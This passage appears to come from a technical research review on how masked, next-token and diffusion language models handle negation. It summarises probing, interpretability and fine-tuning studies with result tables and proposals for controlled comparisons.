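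It is unclear why losing information should help, but the early hidden states of a diffusion model may contain noise that the autoencoder removes. The effect appeared in both LLaDA and Dream, even though Dream was almost indistinguishable from Qwen2.5 by Goel and colleagues' measure. Diffusion training may therefore have changed something in Dream's early layers that cosine similarity doesn't detect. The effect may instead come from the test, since the diffusion models were predicting hidden words in damaged text while the next-token models were reading intact text. Running Qwen2.5 on damaged text would help distinguish between these two explanations.

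The features also gave some control over what the models wrote. Wang and colleagues added a feature's direction to the hidden states during generation, then scored the text on how far it moved towards the feature's topic and how fluent it remained. At layer 27, the best score was 0.38 for Dream and −0.02 for Qwen2.5, while at layer 14 Qwen2.5 led by 0.14 to 0.11. But in the diffusion models, the direction was added again at each of 30 steps, so their advantage in the deep layers may come from this repetition rather than from the pretraining objective's effect on the hidden states.

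Wang and colleagues gave Dream, a diffusion model, 800 school mathematics questions and changed only the order in which it filled in its answers. It answered 8% correctly with a random order, and 56% and 59% with two orders that began with its most confident predictions. The result of comparing a diffusion model with a next-token model can therefore depend heavily on a setting unrelated to pretraining.

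In the confident orders, a word's features also kept changing in the deep layers after the word was fixed, which can't happen under a causal mask. If the same happens to prompt words, a diffusion model's hidden state for "not" could change while the model writes its answer, and researchers would have to apply a probe at several steps to track it.

Finally, Wang and colleagues tested whether autoencoders trained on Dream before instruction tuning still worked on the tuned version. They worked at five of the six layers tested but failed at the deepest, layer 27. Instruction tuning seems to have left most of Dream's features usable and changed the last layers more. This suggests that pretraining may determine much of what the earlier layers contain.

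### Negation, scope and rules

None of these experiments measured negation, scope or conditional rules separately. The closest tests were MNLI, where the answer for some sentence pairs depends on a negation, and WinoGender, which requires a model to connect a pronoun to the right person. Alajrami and Aletras probed for tense, number and word order. Vicentino measured losses and variety. Goel and colleagues tested mathematics and programming, which do require a model to follow instructions, but their scores don't distinguish a misread condition from a mistake in arithmetic.

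The small gaps on MNLI don't show how much the objective matters for negation, because they are averages over all pairs. If one pair in twenty depended on a negation and the two kinds of model were equally good at the rest, the gap of 1.9 points between the largest Ettin models would mean a gap of 38 points on the pairs that depended on negation. But the whole gap could also come from other pairs, with no difference on negation.

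MNLI scores also come after further training on the task, so they measure what a model can learn to do with its hidden states. A model that ignored "not" after pretraining might have learned to use it from the MNLI examples. The paired experiments do establish that changing the loss and mask together can alter how well a model relates one sentence to another, even when the training text is identical. The gap between the Ettin pairs on MNLI never exceeded 3.6 points, while increasing the next-token model from 17 million to 1 billion parameters raised its score by 12.3 points.

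The Ettin models would allow a first direct test without any new pretraining. A researcher could write several thousand instructions like the refund example and train the same kind of probe on both models in each pair to predict the scope of each negation or condition. For a fair comparison, the probe should also read a hidden state at the end of the instruction, where even the next-token models have access to the whole rule. Activation patching between versions of an instruction with "not" and with "now" would then show whether the models use the information the probe finds.

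That test would still combine the effects of the loss and the mask. Separating them would take four new models with the same text and architecture:

1. A next-token model with a causal mask and intact input.
2. The same model with tokens hidden from the input at random, as in Gao and colleagues' experiment.
3. A model with a causal mask and the same damaged input that is scored only on the hidden tokens.
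4. The third model with a fully visible mask.

Each model differs from the previous one in a single respect. If the second model handled "not" worse than the first, hiding the cues would be responsible. A difference between the second and third would come from which predictions count, and a difference between the third and fourth would come from the mask. The researcher could train each model with several random seeds and record scores throughout training, then compare the models both after equal computation and at equal accuracy on ordinary text.

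## Do masked models ignore "not" more than next-token models do?

Masked models have had a reputation for ignoring negation since 2019, when two papers reported that BERT prefers "bird" to "tree" as the end of "A robin is not a" and completes "Birds cannot" with "fly". Some later work blames masked prediction, but most of the tests covered only masked models, and next-token models failed in much the same way when researchers tested them. These tests can't measure the effect of the objective because the models differ in many other ways too. They can show whether the failure is limited to masked models and whether all masked models have it.

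### Filling in facts

Ettinger (2019), in *What BERT is not*, built 72 short test items from 18 nouns, following a 1983 experiment on human readers. BERT had to fill the gap at the end of "A robin is a …" and "A robin is not a …", and Ettinger compared the probabilities of a true and a false ending. Both sizes of BERT preferred the true ending in all of the affirmative sentences and in none of the negative ones. The larger model's top five words after "A robin is not a" were "robin", "bird", "penguin", "man" and "fly". (In the 1983 experiment, an electrical response in readers' brains about 400 milliseconds after a word showed the same pattern.)

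BERT doesn't ignore every "not", and the result depended heavily on the sentence. Ettinger added 16 items from another experiment, including some that people might naturally say, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very …". The larger BERT preferred the true ending in all of the natural negative sentences and in none of the less natural ones, such as "Vitamins and proteins are not very …". Ettinger suspects that the natural statements are more common in the training text.

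The other 2019 paper, Kassner and Schütze's *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, did include next-token models. Kassner and Schütze inserted "not" or a similar word into 42,867 fill-in-the-blank facts. They tested BERT, the next-token model Transformer-XL, and ELMo, which combines a left-to-right next-word predictor with a right-to-left one. The table shows how often adding the negation left a model's top word unchanged. Lower is better, assuming that a fact and its negation should not have the same answer.

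| Source of the facts | Facts | Transformer-XL | ELMo, larger version | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata, many subjects to one answer | 20,006 | 46.6% | 89.4% | 45.0% |
| Wikidata, many subjects to many answers | 13,096 | 44.2% | 80.5% | 54.2% |
| ConceptNet (common sense) | 2,996 | 32.0% | 53.5% | 31.3% |
| SQuAD (reworded questions) | 305 | 46.9% | 53.1% | 41.9% |

BERT-large kept its answer after negation about as often as Transformer-XL, and less often than ELMo. Kassner and Schütze also compared each model's full ranking of words before and after negation. BERT-large's ranking changed more than Transformer-XL's in seven of eight groups of facts. They concluded that BERT handled negation best of the models they tested, though still badly. So one of the two papers that gave masked models their reputation for ignoring "not" found next-token models to be no better. The models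 also differed in training text, size and architecture, so BERT's small lead isn't evidence for masking either.

Kassner and Schütze also trained a BERT-base model from scratch on an artificial language in which negative sentences were as common as affirmative ones. Its sentences took the form "x is good" and "x is not bad", with 200 names and ten pairs of opposite adjectives. For 70% of the names, the training text contained both kinds of sentence. For the rest it contained only one kind, and the model had to infer the other from the pattern. The model reached 90% accuracy on sentences it had seen and 20% on new ones. After further training on sentences labelled true or false, it classified new sentences perfectly.

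In *To Learn or Not to Learn*, Bhattarai and Erk (2024) interpret this as a sign that masked prediction can't teach negation in a way that generalizes. But Kassner and Schütze trained no next-token model on the same sentences, so any kind of word prediction might fail the same way. Training one would take few resources. The comparison would be unusually clean because the word to predict comes last and both models would see everything before it.

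The explanations in the two 2019 papers don't depend on masking. Kassner and Schütze suspect that negative sentences are too rare in training text. Ettinger argues that a model uses whatever cues best predict the missing word, and that "not" is often a poor one. Next-token models are trained on the same kind of text, so they should also rely on "robin" more than on "not".

### Prompts that rule out one word

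Gubelmann and Handschuh (2022), in *Context Matters*, object that these prompts have no definite right answer. Someone looking at an ostrich might well say "Birds cannot fly", and a language model can't tell that the sentence is supposed to come from a biology lesson. Hosseini, Hjelm and colleagues (2021) give a good example, perhaps unintentionally, in *Understanding by Understanding Not*. After they retrained BERT to handle negation, its top completion of "Charles Nodier did not die in" was "vain", which is a reasonable way to finish the sentence.

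Gubelmann and Handschuh therefore wrote prompts that contain all the information needed to complete them correctly. They had a model complete "Jessica is a printer and she likes to …". If it predicted "draw", they gave it "Jessica is a printer who doesn't like to draw. However, she does like to …". Here "draw" is wrong regardless of any facts about the world, but it is also the word the model would otherwise be most likely to predict. Other prompts used verbs that the model had ranked much lower. The 43 templates produced about 12 million different sentences.

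The best model was a version of RoBERTa-large, a masked model similar to BERT, with further training on Wikipedia sentences. It repeated the verb about 8% of the time when the first sentence ruled it out and 52% when the first sentence was affirmative. The equivalent version of BERT-large repeated the forbidden verb almost 40% of the time when that verb had been its top prediction, but only about 2% when the verb had ranked around 50th or lower. A strong prior preference for a word seems to cause much of BERT's failure to account for the negation.

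Kletz, Amsili and Candito (2023) repeated part of this experiment in *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set* and found two flaws. The affirmative prompts differed from the negative ones in more than negation. In the affirmative prompts, Jessica "tries to draw as often as possible", often with "so" or "really" added. When neither version contained these words, RoBERTa-large repeated the verb in 44.2% of affirmative prompts and 27.3% of negative ones. With "really" in both versions, the figures were 94.1% and 25.3%. Adding a word unrelated to negation therefore raised the apparent effect of negation from 17 points to 69.

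The other flaw is that the test counted avoiding the verb after "doesn't like to draw" as a success even when the model didn't repeat the verb in the affirmative version. In those cases, avoiding the verb doesn't show that the model responded to "not".

Kletz and colleagues fixed both problems. Their prompts follow one pattern, "Jessica is a dancer who likes to smoke. She is happy to …", and they kept only the cases where the model repeats the verb. They then changed the prompt in four ways and measured how often the model switched to another word. (Each model has its own set of prompts, because each repeats different verbs.)

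| Change to the prompt | Should the model switch? | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "doesn't like to smoke" | yes | 1.2% | 16.5% | 66.9% | 82.8% |
| "isn't happy to" | yes | 3.6% | 44.7% | 27.7% | 64.7% |
| both of these | no | 1.5% | 9.7% | 12.1% | 43.5% |
| "is very happy to" | no | 25.5% | 42.9% | 23.3% | 26.0% |

(For RoBERTa-base, the paper's text gives 46.7% and 20.7% in place of 66.9% and 27.7%. The figures above come from its results table.)

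BERT-base switched more often when the prompt gained a "very" than when it gained a "not". BERT-large reacted to "isn't" about as much as to "very", so its apparent success on the earlier test may have had little to do with negation. Only RoBERTa-large reacted to each negation clearly more than to "very". It also connected the negation to the right person: "doesn't like" made it switch 64.1% of the time when both sentences used the same name, compared with 1.9% to 10.8% when the second sentence was about someone else. Kletz and colleagues conclude that RoBERTa-large has some grasp of verbal negation. That grasp is far from complete, since the model also switched 43.5% of the time when both sentences were negative and repeating the verb would have been natural.

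BERT and RoBERTa have the same architecture and the same main objective, masked prediction. RoBERTa was trained for longer on about ten times as much text, without BERT's second task of judging whether one passage follows another. After "doesn't like", RoBERTa-base switched 66.9% of the time and BERT-base 1.2%, so masked prediction can't be the whole reason BERT-base ignores the negation.

The same test may work on next-token models, although Kletz and colleagues say that generative models would need a completely different one. The gap comes at the end of the prompt, so a next-token model could predict the word after "She is happy to". The Ettin pairs would be the obvious models to try, because the two models in each pair share their training text and architecture. Researchers could keep the prompts where both models in a pair repeat the verb, then compare how often each one switches to a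 different verb when the prompt is negated.

### Next-token and encoder-decoder models

Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023), in *Language models are not naysayers*, gave next-token models 3,360 negated facts such as "An expectorant isn't a type of …". Each prompt comes with a list $W$ of wrong answers. If $w_i$ is the model's $i$-th choice and $c_i$ its confidence in that word, the error score over the top $k$ words is

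$$\text{WHR}_k = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} c_i\,\mathbf{1}[w_i \in W]}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} c_i}$$

A score of 0.1 means that a tenth of the model's confidence in its top words went to wrong answers. The smallest GPT-Neo model (125 million parameters) scored about the same as BERT-base (110 million). Larger models did worse, with GPT-J (6 billion) scoring 0.083 and GPT-3 (175 billion) scoring 0.172. Truong and colleagues connect this to memorization. A model that has learned more facts will favour "medicine" more strongly, much as BERT-large made most of its errors on the verbs it favoured most.

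The tied scores of the smallest GPT-Neo and BERT-base allow only a rough comparison. The scoring counts any word outside the list as correct, even an irrelevant one. A next-token model can also begin a longer phrase, while BERT has to finish the sentence in one word.

Both kinds of model also tend to repeat what they have just read. When Truong and colleagues put the true fact before its negation, as in "An expectorant is a type of medicine. An expectorant isn't a type of …", the error score rose sharply. Kassner and Schütze had earlier found that BERT completed "Talk? Birds can …" with "talk".

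Truong and colleagues then tested whether models can reason with negation by having them decide whether one sentence follows from another. The models included FLAN-T5-XXL, an instruction-tuned encoder-decoder model with 11 billion parameters, and InstructGPT, the instruction-tuned version of GPT-3. For both of these models, the prompt included a sentence saying that the question required reasoning about negation. The table gives accuracy without any training on the tasks.

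| Test | Guessing | GPT-3 | InstructGPT | FLAN-T5-XXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negated SNLI | 33% | 26.7% | 67.3% | 47.7% |
| Negated MNLI | 33% | 35.9% | 62.5% | 35.4% |
| Negated RTE | 50% | 52.5% | 80.7% | 77.0% |
| NaN-NLI (part of a sentence negated) | 33% | 46.9% | 68.2% | 37.6% |
| MoNLI (negation with broader and narrower terms) | 50% | 54.0% | 40.0% | 50.0% |

FLAN-T5 clearly beat GPT-3 on two of the five tests despite being about a sixteenth of its size. But InstructGPT, the instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, beat GPT-3 by more on the same two tests, so FLAN-T5's lead isn't evidence that having an encoder helps. Truong and colleagues point out that InstructGPT's tuning data may have contained similar tasks.

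A fairer test of the encoder-decoder objective is T5 before instruction tuning. Bhattarai and Erk summarize a 2023 benchmark by García-Ferrero and colleagues in which models classify sentences as true or false. T5-XXL, which was trained on span corruption, did worse than guessing on the negative sentences, and so did the next-token models LLaMA-65B and Falcon-40B. A model that ignores "not" would be expected to score below chance, because it would judge each negative sentence as if it were affirmative. Instruction-tuned models of both types classified the simpler negative sentences accurately but struggled when the sentence contained a distractor.

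Next-token models have trouble with negated instructions too. According to the survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023), their performance is often more than 50% worse on negated task prompts than on the originals. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that open-weight next-token models still often answer questions involving negation incorrectly.

These results make it hard to argue that masking causes models to ignore "not". But they don't show that masked and next-token models are equally sensitive to negation, because no one has run the same test on models that differ only in pretraining objective.

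### Repairing negation with a different training task

Several groups have tried to improve how pretrained models handle negation by training them further on a new task. These experiments could show that the objective matters after all, but a new task nearly always comes with new text, and the text alone might account for any improvement.

Hosseini and colleagues gave BERT a true sentence followed by its negation, such as "Humans have a rational soul. Humans do not have a rational …". They then penalized the model for predicting the word $x_u$ that would make the second sentence contradict the first:

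$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{unlikely}} = -\log\big(1 - p_\theta(x_u \mid x)\big)$$

The loss is 2.3 when the model gives "soul" a probability of 0.9, and 0.1 when the probability is 0.1. Ordinary masked prediction raises the probability of the word that appeared in the text, and lowers the probability of other words only as a side effect.

On the negated facts from Kassner and Schütze, the average error rate over the four sources fell from 9.0% to 3.9%. Hosseini and colleagues also trained a control model that was only rewarded for keeping its original predictions. Its error rate was 8.0%, so most of the drop came from the penalty rather than the extra training. The control doesn't show what ordinary masked prediction on the negated sentences would have achieved. A low error rate on these facts is also weak evidence of understanding, because a model could reach zero by answering at random whenever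 the input contains a negation (Rezaei and Blanco, 2025, *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*).

Bhattarai and Erk used ELECTRA-Small, a model with about 14 million parameters that learns by replaced-token detection. A second model fills gaps in a text, and ELECTRA marks each word as original or replaced. To teach negation, Bhattarai and Erk labelled a word as "replaced" if it made the sentence false or inconsistent. In "Berlin is not the capital of Germany", for example, the label could go on "Berlin". They made one training set of 1,448 examples from inference tests and another of 140,000 examples from fill-in-the-blank facts, and mixed both with ordinary text.

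This experiment is better evidence about data than about the objective, because ELECTRA had already been trained with replaced-token detection. Before the extra training, it scored 50.4% on the negated version of the inference test RTE, where guessing gets 50%. Training on the smaller set raised this to 54.5%, and the larger one raised it to 70.3%. The loss was the same in all three cases, so it can't explain the gain. The number of examples and the meaning of the labels did change. The labels now indicated what was false, which ordinary text rarely does. Labels for true and false also improved results in Kassner and Schütze's experiment with an artificial language.

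Rezaei and Blanco designed two training tasks that need no human labels. In one, the model predicts from a sentence whether the next sentence contains a negation. In the other, it classifies the second of two sentences as either the real continuation or a copy with the negation added or removed. After "The computer screen stayed blank", the real continuation might be "It didn't display any images" and the altered one "It displayed some images". They trained BERT and RoBERTa on up to a million pairs from Wikipedia, then tested them on CondaQA, a set of questions about passages containing negation and edited versions of those passages.

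| Model | Accuracy before | After predicting negation | After judging continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 45.4% | 47.2% | 47.8% |
| BERT-large | 48.5% | 51.8% | 51.9% |
| RoBERTa-base | 48.2% | 56.1% | 57.3% |
| RoBERTa-large | 64.9% | 67.3% | 68.0% |

The two tasks are quite different, yet their results are never more than 1.2 points apart. This may be because the models benefited mainly from the text, half of which was negative. Rezaei and Blanco did not train a control model with masked prediction on the same text, which they considered redundant because BERT and RoBERTa had already trained on Wikipedia that way. But only about 9% of Wikipedia's sentences contain a negation cue, by a count that Bhattarai and Erk cite, so the new text was much richer in negation.

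There is some evidence that training on text containing negation helps even without a new task. Gubelmann and Handschuh continued training their models on 315,000 selected Wikipedia sentences. *Language Model Behavior* describes this as training on more negation with the original objective, and reports that masked models then became much less likely to predict a word that the context had negated. *Beyond Distributional Hypothesis* (2022) presents another added task, which teaches BERT the definitions of words. It reports better results than Hosseini and colleagues on negated SNLI and MNLI, and suggests that a leading cause is the many negations in the definitions.

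The variation in test scores is another reason for caution. Hosseini and colleagues measured 65.5% for the original BERT-base on negated RTE, while Rezaei and Blanco measured 52.7% for the same model. In Rezaei and Blanco's experiment, training the model to judge continuations raised its score to 74.5%, but training it on both tasks together raised the score only to 57.8%. Details of the training run could easily produce a ten-point gain on this test.

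ELECTRA struggled with negated MNLI for a different reason. It scored about 61% with or without extra training. When Bhattarai and Erk removed every "neutral" pair from training and testing, leaving only implication and contradiction, the original ELECTRA scored 88.9%. Apparently it could use negation well enough to choose between those two answers, but couldn't recognize when a pair with a negated sentence was neither.

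Researchers could separate the effect of the task from that of the text by further training both models in an Ettin pair on Rezaei and Blanco's sentences, once with each model's original objective and, separately, once with the task of judging continuations. If training with the original objective produced most of the gain, the gain would come mainly from the text. If the masked model gained more from the text than the next-token model did, that would be the first real sign that the pretraining objective affects how easily a model learns negation.

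### Diffusion models

No published study appears to have run these tests on a masked diffusion model. Of the models above, XLNet is the most similar, because it learns to predict words in shuffled orders. The random-order theorem shows that masked diffusion does much the same, though XLNet predicts only the last words of each order and so has more of the sentence as context. In Gubelmann and Handschuh's tests, the original XLNet produced mostly ungrammatical answers. After further training, it repeated the forbidden verb about 8% of the time, as RoBERTa-large did. But when they inserted a misleading sentence such as "Of course, many people like to draw", XLNet's error rate rose to 43% or more, while RoBERTa-large's stayed at or below 12%. The two models differ in too many ways for us to infer much about shuffled prediction from these results.

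The prompts from Kletz and colleagues would suit a diffusion model well because they leave one gap in an otherwise complete text, as happens in the model's training when the masking rate is close to zero. Prabhudesai and colleagues have trained diffusion and next-token models with the same backbone, and pairs like theirs would make the comparison fairly direct. In diffusion training, half of the training weight on each later word comes from examples where "not" is hidden. If the model learns from this to predict words without relying on the negation, it should repeat "smoke" after "doesn't like to smoke" more often than a next-token model that is equally good at predicting ordinary text.

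## What happens inside a model when it reads "not"?

When a model completes "A robin is not a" with "bird", the word "not" may have had no effect, or an effect too weak to change the answer. The completion is the same either way, so researchers have to look at the model's probabilities and hidden states to tell which happened. Two studies from 2026 did this in detail for next-token models. Both found that "not" often changes what happens inside the model even when the answer stays wrong, but they give different explanations for the wrong answer.

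### Accuracy and sensitivity

Zhou and colleagues built 648 pairs of prompts, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and the same sentence with "indeed" in place of "not". For each pair they chose one correct answer to the negated prompt, such as "dog", and one to the affirmative prompt, such as "frog". They tested six models of roughly 7 billion parameters before instruction tuning, so that anything they found would come from pretraining.

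They then compared the logits of the two answers. Let $\Delta(P)$ be the logit of "dog" minus the logit of "frog" after prompt $P$. The model is accurate on the negated prompt if it favours "dog", and sensitive to negation if its preference is closer to "dog" after "not" than after "indeed":

$$\text{accurate: } \Delta(P_{\text{not}}) > 0 \qquad\qquad \text{sensitive: } \Delta(P_{\text{not}}) > \Delta(P_{\text{indeed}})$$

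Suppose "frog" leads by 6 logits after "indeed" and by 1 after "not". The odds in favour of "frog" drop from about 400:1 to less than 3:1, so the model is sensitive to "not". But it is inaccurate, because it still favours "frog".

This combination was common. The models were accurate on 92% to 97% of the affirmative prompts but only 45% to 58% of the negated ones, where guessing would score 50%. Their sensitivity was 95% to 98%. When Zhou and colleagues averaged the logits of several right answers to each prompt, accuracy on the negated prompts was only 53% to 64%, so the choice of "dog" over other animals explains few of the failures.

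Sensitivity is an easy test to pass, because a tiny shift counts as much as a large one. The word "indeed" might also raise the score of "frog" by itself, in which case a model that ignored "not" would still count as sensitive. This worry is reasonable because Kletz and colleagues found that BERT-base reacted more to "very" than to "not". Following "not" through the model's layers gives better evidence that it has its own effect.

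### Suppression and construction

Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, which work in parallel and can move different information between tokens. It also has a feed-forward network, usually called an MLP, which processes each token's vector separately.

Zhou and colleagues considered two ways these parts could get from "not an amphibian" to "dog". Under the suppression hypothesis, the model raises the scores of animals in general and then lowers those of amphibians, without needing to represent "not an amphibian" as a concept. Under the construction hypothesis, it first builds a vector for "not an amphibian", which combines with "animal" to raise the scores of mammals and birds. Earlier research favoured suppression because it had found attention heads that lower the score of whatever word they attend to.

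They traced the process in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers. Attention first moves information about "not" to the word it negates. A simple classifier trained on the hidden states at "amphibian" could tell the "not" prompts from the "indeed" prompts almost perfectly by layer 4, so heads in the first few layers must have brought the information there.

To find where the model uses the negation, Zhou and colleagues intervened at the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word. They replaced the attention output of a few neighbouring layers with the output from the affirmative prompt and counted how often a correct answer flipped. In a separate test, they blocked attention in those layers by letting the last token attend only to itself and to the first token of the text, a marker with no content. The last token already gave these two tokens 64% to 80%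 of its attention, so blocking the rest is a fairly mild disturbance. Both methods pointed to the middle of the network. In Llama, blocking attention around layer 14 sharply reduced accuracy on negated prompts.

Zhou and colleagues then used the logit lens to get an idea of what these layers were sending. The attention output promoted "solid" for "not gas", "America" for "not in Asia", and "inland" for "not located near the ocean". They had another language model read the ten most promoted words at each of layers 10 to 18. It found a word related to the negated phrase, as "solid" is to "not gas", for more than 80% of the prompts. For more than 30%, it found words related to the original concept among those the attention output suppressed most, such as "Europeans" for "not in Europe". They conclude that the models use both mechanisms and that construction matters more.

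The two percentages don't measure how much each mechanism contributes to the answer. A prompt counted if just one of 90 words was suitable, and under the judging model's instructions, "Remaining" qualified as related to "not biodegradable". Still, the count was highest at layer 14, where blocking attention did the most damage, so it probably isn't just noise. Running the same count on affirmative prompts would show how often such words turn up by chance.

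There is less evidence for the last step, from a general idea such as "solid" to a specific word. Zhou and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for features in Llama's later MLPs that made the right answers more likely. In the "not gas" example, they found one that favours "metal" and "silver". They inspected about 20 prompts by hand and found such features for eight.

### Late attention and the wrong answer

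If the middle layers produce "solid" for "not gas", something in the later layers must be bringing back the wrong answers. Zhou and colleagues blocked attention at the last token in every layer from a chosen starting layer to the final one. The table shows the result for the starting layer that worked best in each model.

| Model | Accuracy on negated prompts | With late attention blocked | Blocked from layer |
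|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 50.5% | 67.8% | 17 of 32 |
| Qwen2.5 | 57.6% | 65.4% | 23 of 28 |
| Qwen3 | 55.7% | 64.2% | 28 of 36 |
| Gemma-2 | 49.7% | 66.1% | 27 of 42 |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 45.2% | 65.9% | 18 of 32 |
| OLMo-2 | 54.0% | 68.7% | 21 of 32 |

Blocking attention in the later layers made every model more accurate on negated prompts, by 8 to 21 points. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to "shortcut" attention heads, which promote "frog" because it goes with "amphibian", even when "amphibian" is negated. The gains are probably slightly overstated, since they chose the best layer using the same prompts they measured the gains on. Even with this attention blocked, the models still got about a third of the negated prompts wrong, so shortcut heads can't be the only cause of the errors.

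Zhou and colleagues also tested versions of OLMo-2 saved during its pretraining. Accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply at first, then recovered and levelled off, though the model was sensitive to negation from early on. These results are consistent with a simple explanation, that the model quickly learns to associate "frog" with "amphibian" and only later learns to let "not" override the association.

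That explanation isn't specific to next-word prediction. "Frog" and "amphibian" occur near each other in the text whichever words the training program hides, so a masked or diffusion model could learn the same shortcut. We don't know whether it would learn to override the shortcut sooner or later than a next-token model. Zhou and colleagues' test could answer this, and it would require only saved versions of a masked model.

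### Repeating the original answer

In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested instruction-tuned models on questions instead of sentence completions. They took questions from six existing tests and added "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means", so "What is the capital of Spain?" became "What is not the capital of Spain?". They counted how often a model that had answered the original question correctly gave the same answer to the negated one.

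The rate ranged from 37.4% for Gemma 3-27B to 71.1% for Llama 3.1-8B. Two commercial models were no exception: GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its answer 52.0% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 39.7% of the time. (Llama can't process images, so its figure leaves out two visual tests that the commercial models also took. On the other four tests alone, GPT-5.6 Luna's rate was 57.6% and Claude Sonnet 5's was 45.2%.)

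Some of these repetitions may not be failures to understand. Hardly anyone asks what is not the capital of Spain, so a model trained to be helpful might reasonably treat "not" as a slip. Yoon and colleagues checked that the questions were grammatical and clear, but deliberately didn't require them to be natural. Gubelmann and Handschuh raised much the same problem about "Birds cannot fly".

The pattern of repetitions is harder to explain as politeness. Models repeated a ruled-out answer more often when they were more confident in it, though the strength of this effect varied between models. If a model used its knowledge that the capital is Madrid to work out what to exclude, being sure of Madrid should help it avoid that answer. Models also had favourite answers to negated questions, such as one city that they gave repeatedly. In 42 of 44 combinations of model and test, they were more likely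 to repeat the ruled-out answer when it was their favourite.

Yoon and colleagues then traced the process inside four open models, mainly Gemma 3-12B, which has 48 layers. They measured each intervention by how far it moved the model back towards the original answer. If $a$ is the original answer, $b$ is the alternative the model gave under negation, and $g = \log P(b) - \log P(a)$, the measure is

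$$\frac{g_{\text{negated}} - g_{\text{intervened}}}{g_{\text{negated}} - g_{\text{original}}}$$

A value of 0% means the intervention had no effect, and 100% means it undid the whole effect of the negation on the preference between the two answers.

In Gemma 3-12B, as in Zhou and colleagues' models, "not" affected the output mostly through its influence on other words. Undoing its direct influence on the last token moved the model only 1.3% of the way back to its behavior without "not". The larger effects came from the influence of "not" on "the capital of" around layers 8 to 11, and from the influence of those words on the last token around layers 22 to 25.

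Negation changed the last token's hidden state in a similar way from question to question. Yoon and colleagues subtracted the hidden state for the original question from the one for the negated question, and averaged this difference over many questions. At layer 22, the individual differences had an average cosine similarity of 0.85 to the mean. At this layer, the hidden state seems to carry a general signal that the question is negated, but not yet a particular new answer. Subtracting the mean difference at layer 24, at the last token only, raised the rate at which Gemma 3-12B gave the original answer from 4.6% to 41.8%.

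The evidence that one direction carries negation is strong only for Gemma. The same intervention at layer 24 raised Qwen3.5-9B only from 1.1% to 11.6% and left Llama 3.1-8B almost unchanged (19.6% before and 19.7% after), though intervening at other layers worked better in both models.

After the signal arrives, heads that normally fetch the original answer attend less to the word that answer depends on. One head in layer 31 gave "Spain" and similar words 36.3% of its attention in the original questions and 8.6% in the negated ones. Other heads attend more to words such as "the capital of", which keeps the answer within the right category. Some MLP neurons then promote a favoured candidate from that category, such as "Paris". Restoring five of the heads and 256 of the neurons to their values from the original question moved Gemma 35% of the way back to its original preference, compared with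 2% for randomly chosen heads and neurons.

The same changes were smaller in the failures. The layer 31 head's attention to "Spain" fell only to 17.2%. Yoon and colleagues conclude that the correction is too weak to overcome a well-supported answer.

Their interventions support only part of this explanation. In cases where Gemma had repeated its answer, doubling the change in the 256 neurons cut repetition from 100% to 58.6%, so a stronger correction helps. Removing what the retrieval heads took from words like "Spain" cut it only to 94.9%. In all four models, these heads supported the original answer no more strongly in failures than in successes. Confident answers are harder to override, but the experiments don't show that stronger retrieval by these heads is the reason.

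### Where the two accounts disagree

The main disagreement is about why models mishandle negation. Zhou and colleagues argue that the model works out the negation adequately, but separate shortcut heads then override it. Yoon and colleagues argue that the negation process is itself unreliable, because it can be too weak or promote the answer it should exclude.

Part of this may be a difference in description. A head that attends to "amphibian" and promotes "frog" does much the same job as one that attends to "Spain" and promotes "Madrid". Zhou and colleagues would call both shortcut heads, while Yoon and colleagues would call them retrieval heads and point out that negation weakens them without disabling them.

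They also differ on what the model promotes. "Solid" follows from "not gas", so the model seems to have built a concept of what is left. "Paris" is only one of thousands of cities that fit "not the capital of Spain". Yoon and colleagues found that negation moved the model in a similar direction for all questions in a category, even when the answers to exclude were different, and that this direction led to the favourite answer. Both findings could be right, since "not gas" leaves a small set that a model could learn, while "not the capital of Spain" leaves almost everything.

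The balance between suppression and construction is also less clear than it appears from Zhou and colleagues' figures of 80% and 30%. Yoon and colleagues picked their 256 neurons for favouring the alternative over the original answer. When they doubled the change in those neurons, the log-probability of the original answer fell by 8.3 and that of the alternative fell by 1.1. So even these neurons worked mainly by suppressing the original answer.

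Both groups studied a version of Llama 3.1-8B, so a direct test would be easy. Researchers could block late attention while the model answers Yoon and colleagues' questions. If shortcut heads cause the repetitions, most of the repetitions should disappear, while the answers to the original questions should stay the same. If the model loses those answers too, the late heads are the ones that retrieve facts, and calling them a shortcut would be misleading.

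### Different losses on the same negated questions

Yoon and colleagues also trained Gemma 3-12B to handle negation better, and they compared several losses on the same 14,951 pairs of questions, which the repair experiments on BERT had not done. One loss raised the probability of an alternative answer taken from another question of the same type. Another, the unlikelihood loss that Hosseini and colleagues used on BERT, lowered the probability of the original answer. Direct preference optimization (DPO) raised the probability of the alternative relative to that of the original.

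Their own method gives the model no alternative. It takes the change that "not" already causes in the model's logits and multiplies it by a factor $\beta$:

$$\text{target} = \text{logit}(x) + \beta\,\big[\text{logit}(x_{\text{not}}) - \text{logit}(x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the original question and $x_{\text{not}}$ the negated one. The training program uses the smallest $\beta$, from 1 up to a limit of 20, that puts another answer ahead of the original by a margin that is larger when the model was more confident. All four methods also penalized changes to the model's answers to the original questions.

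The table gives results on the five tests that Yoon and colleagues didn't use for training. Variety is 100% minus the share of the most common answer in each category.

| Training loss | Changed the answer | New answer in the right category | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 96.6% | 80.1% |
| Raise an alternative | 86.5% | 99.1% | 39.1% |
| Lower the original (unlikelihood) | 89.4% | 57.7% | 84.5% |
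| Favour the alternative (DPO) | 99.2% | 52.6% | 83.7% |
| Amplify the effect of "not" | 85.0% | 97.6% | 76.3% |

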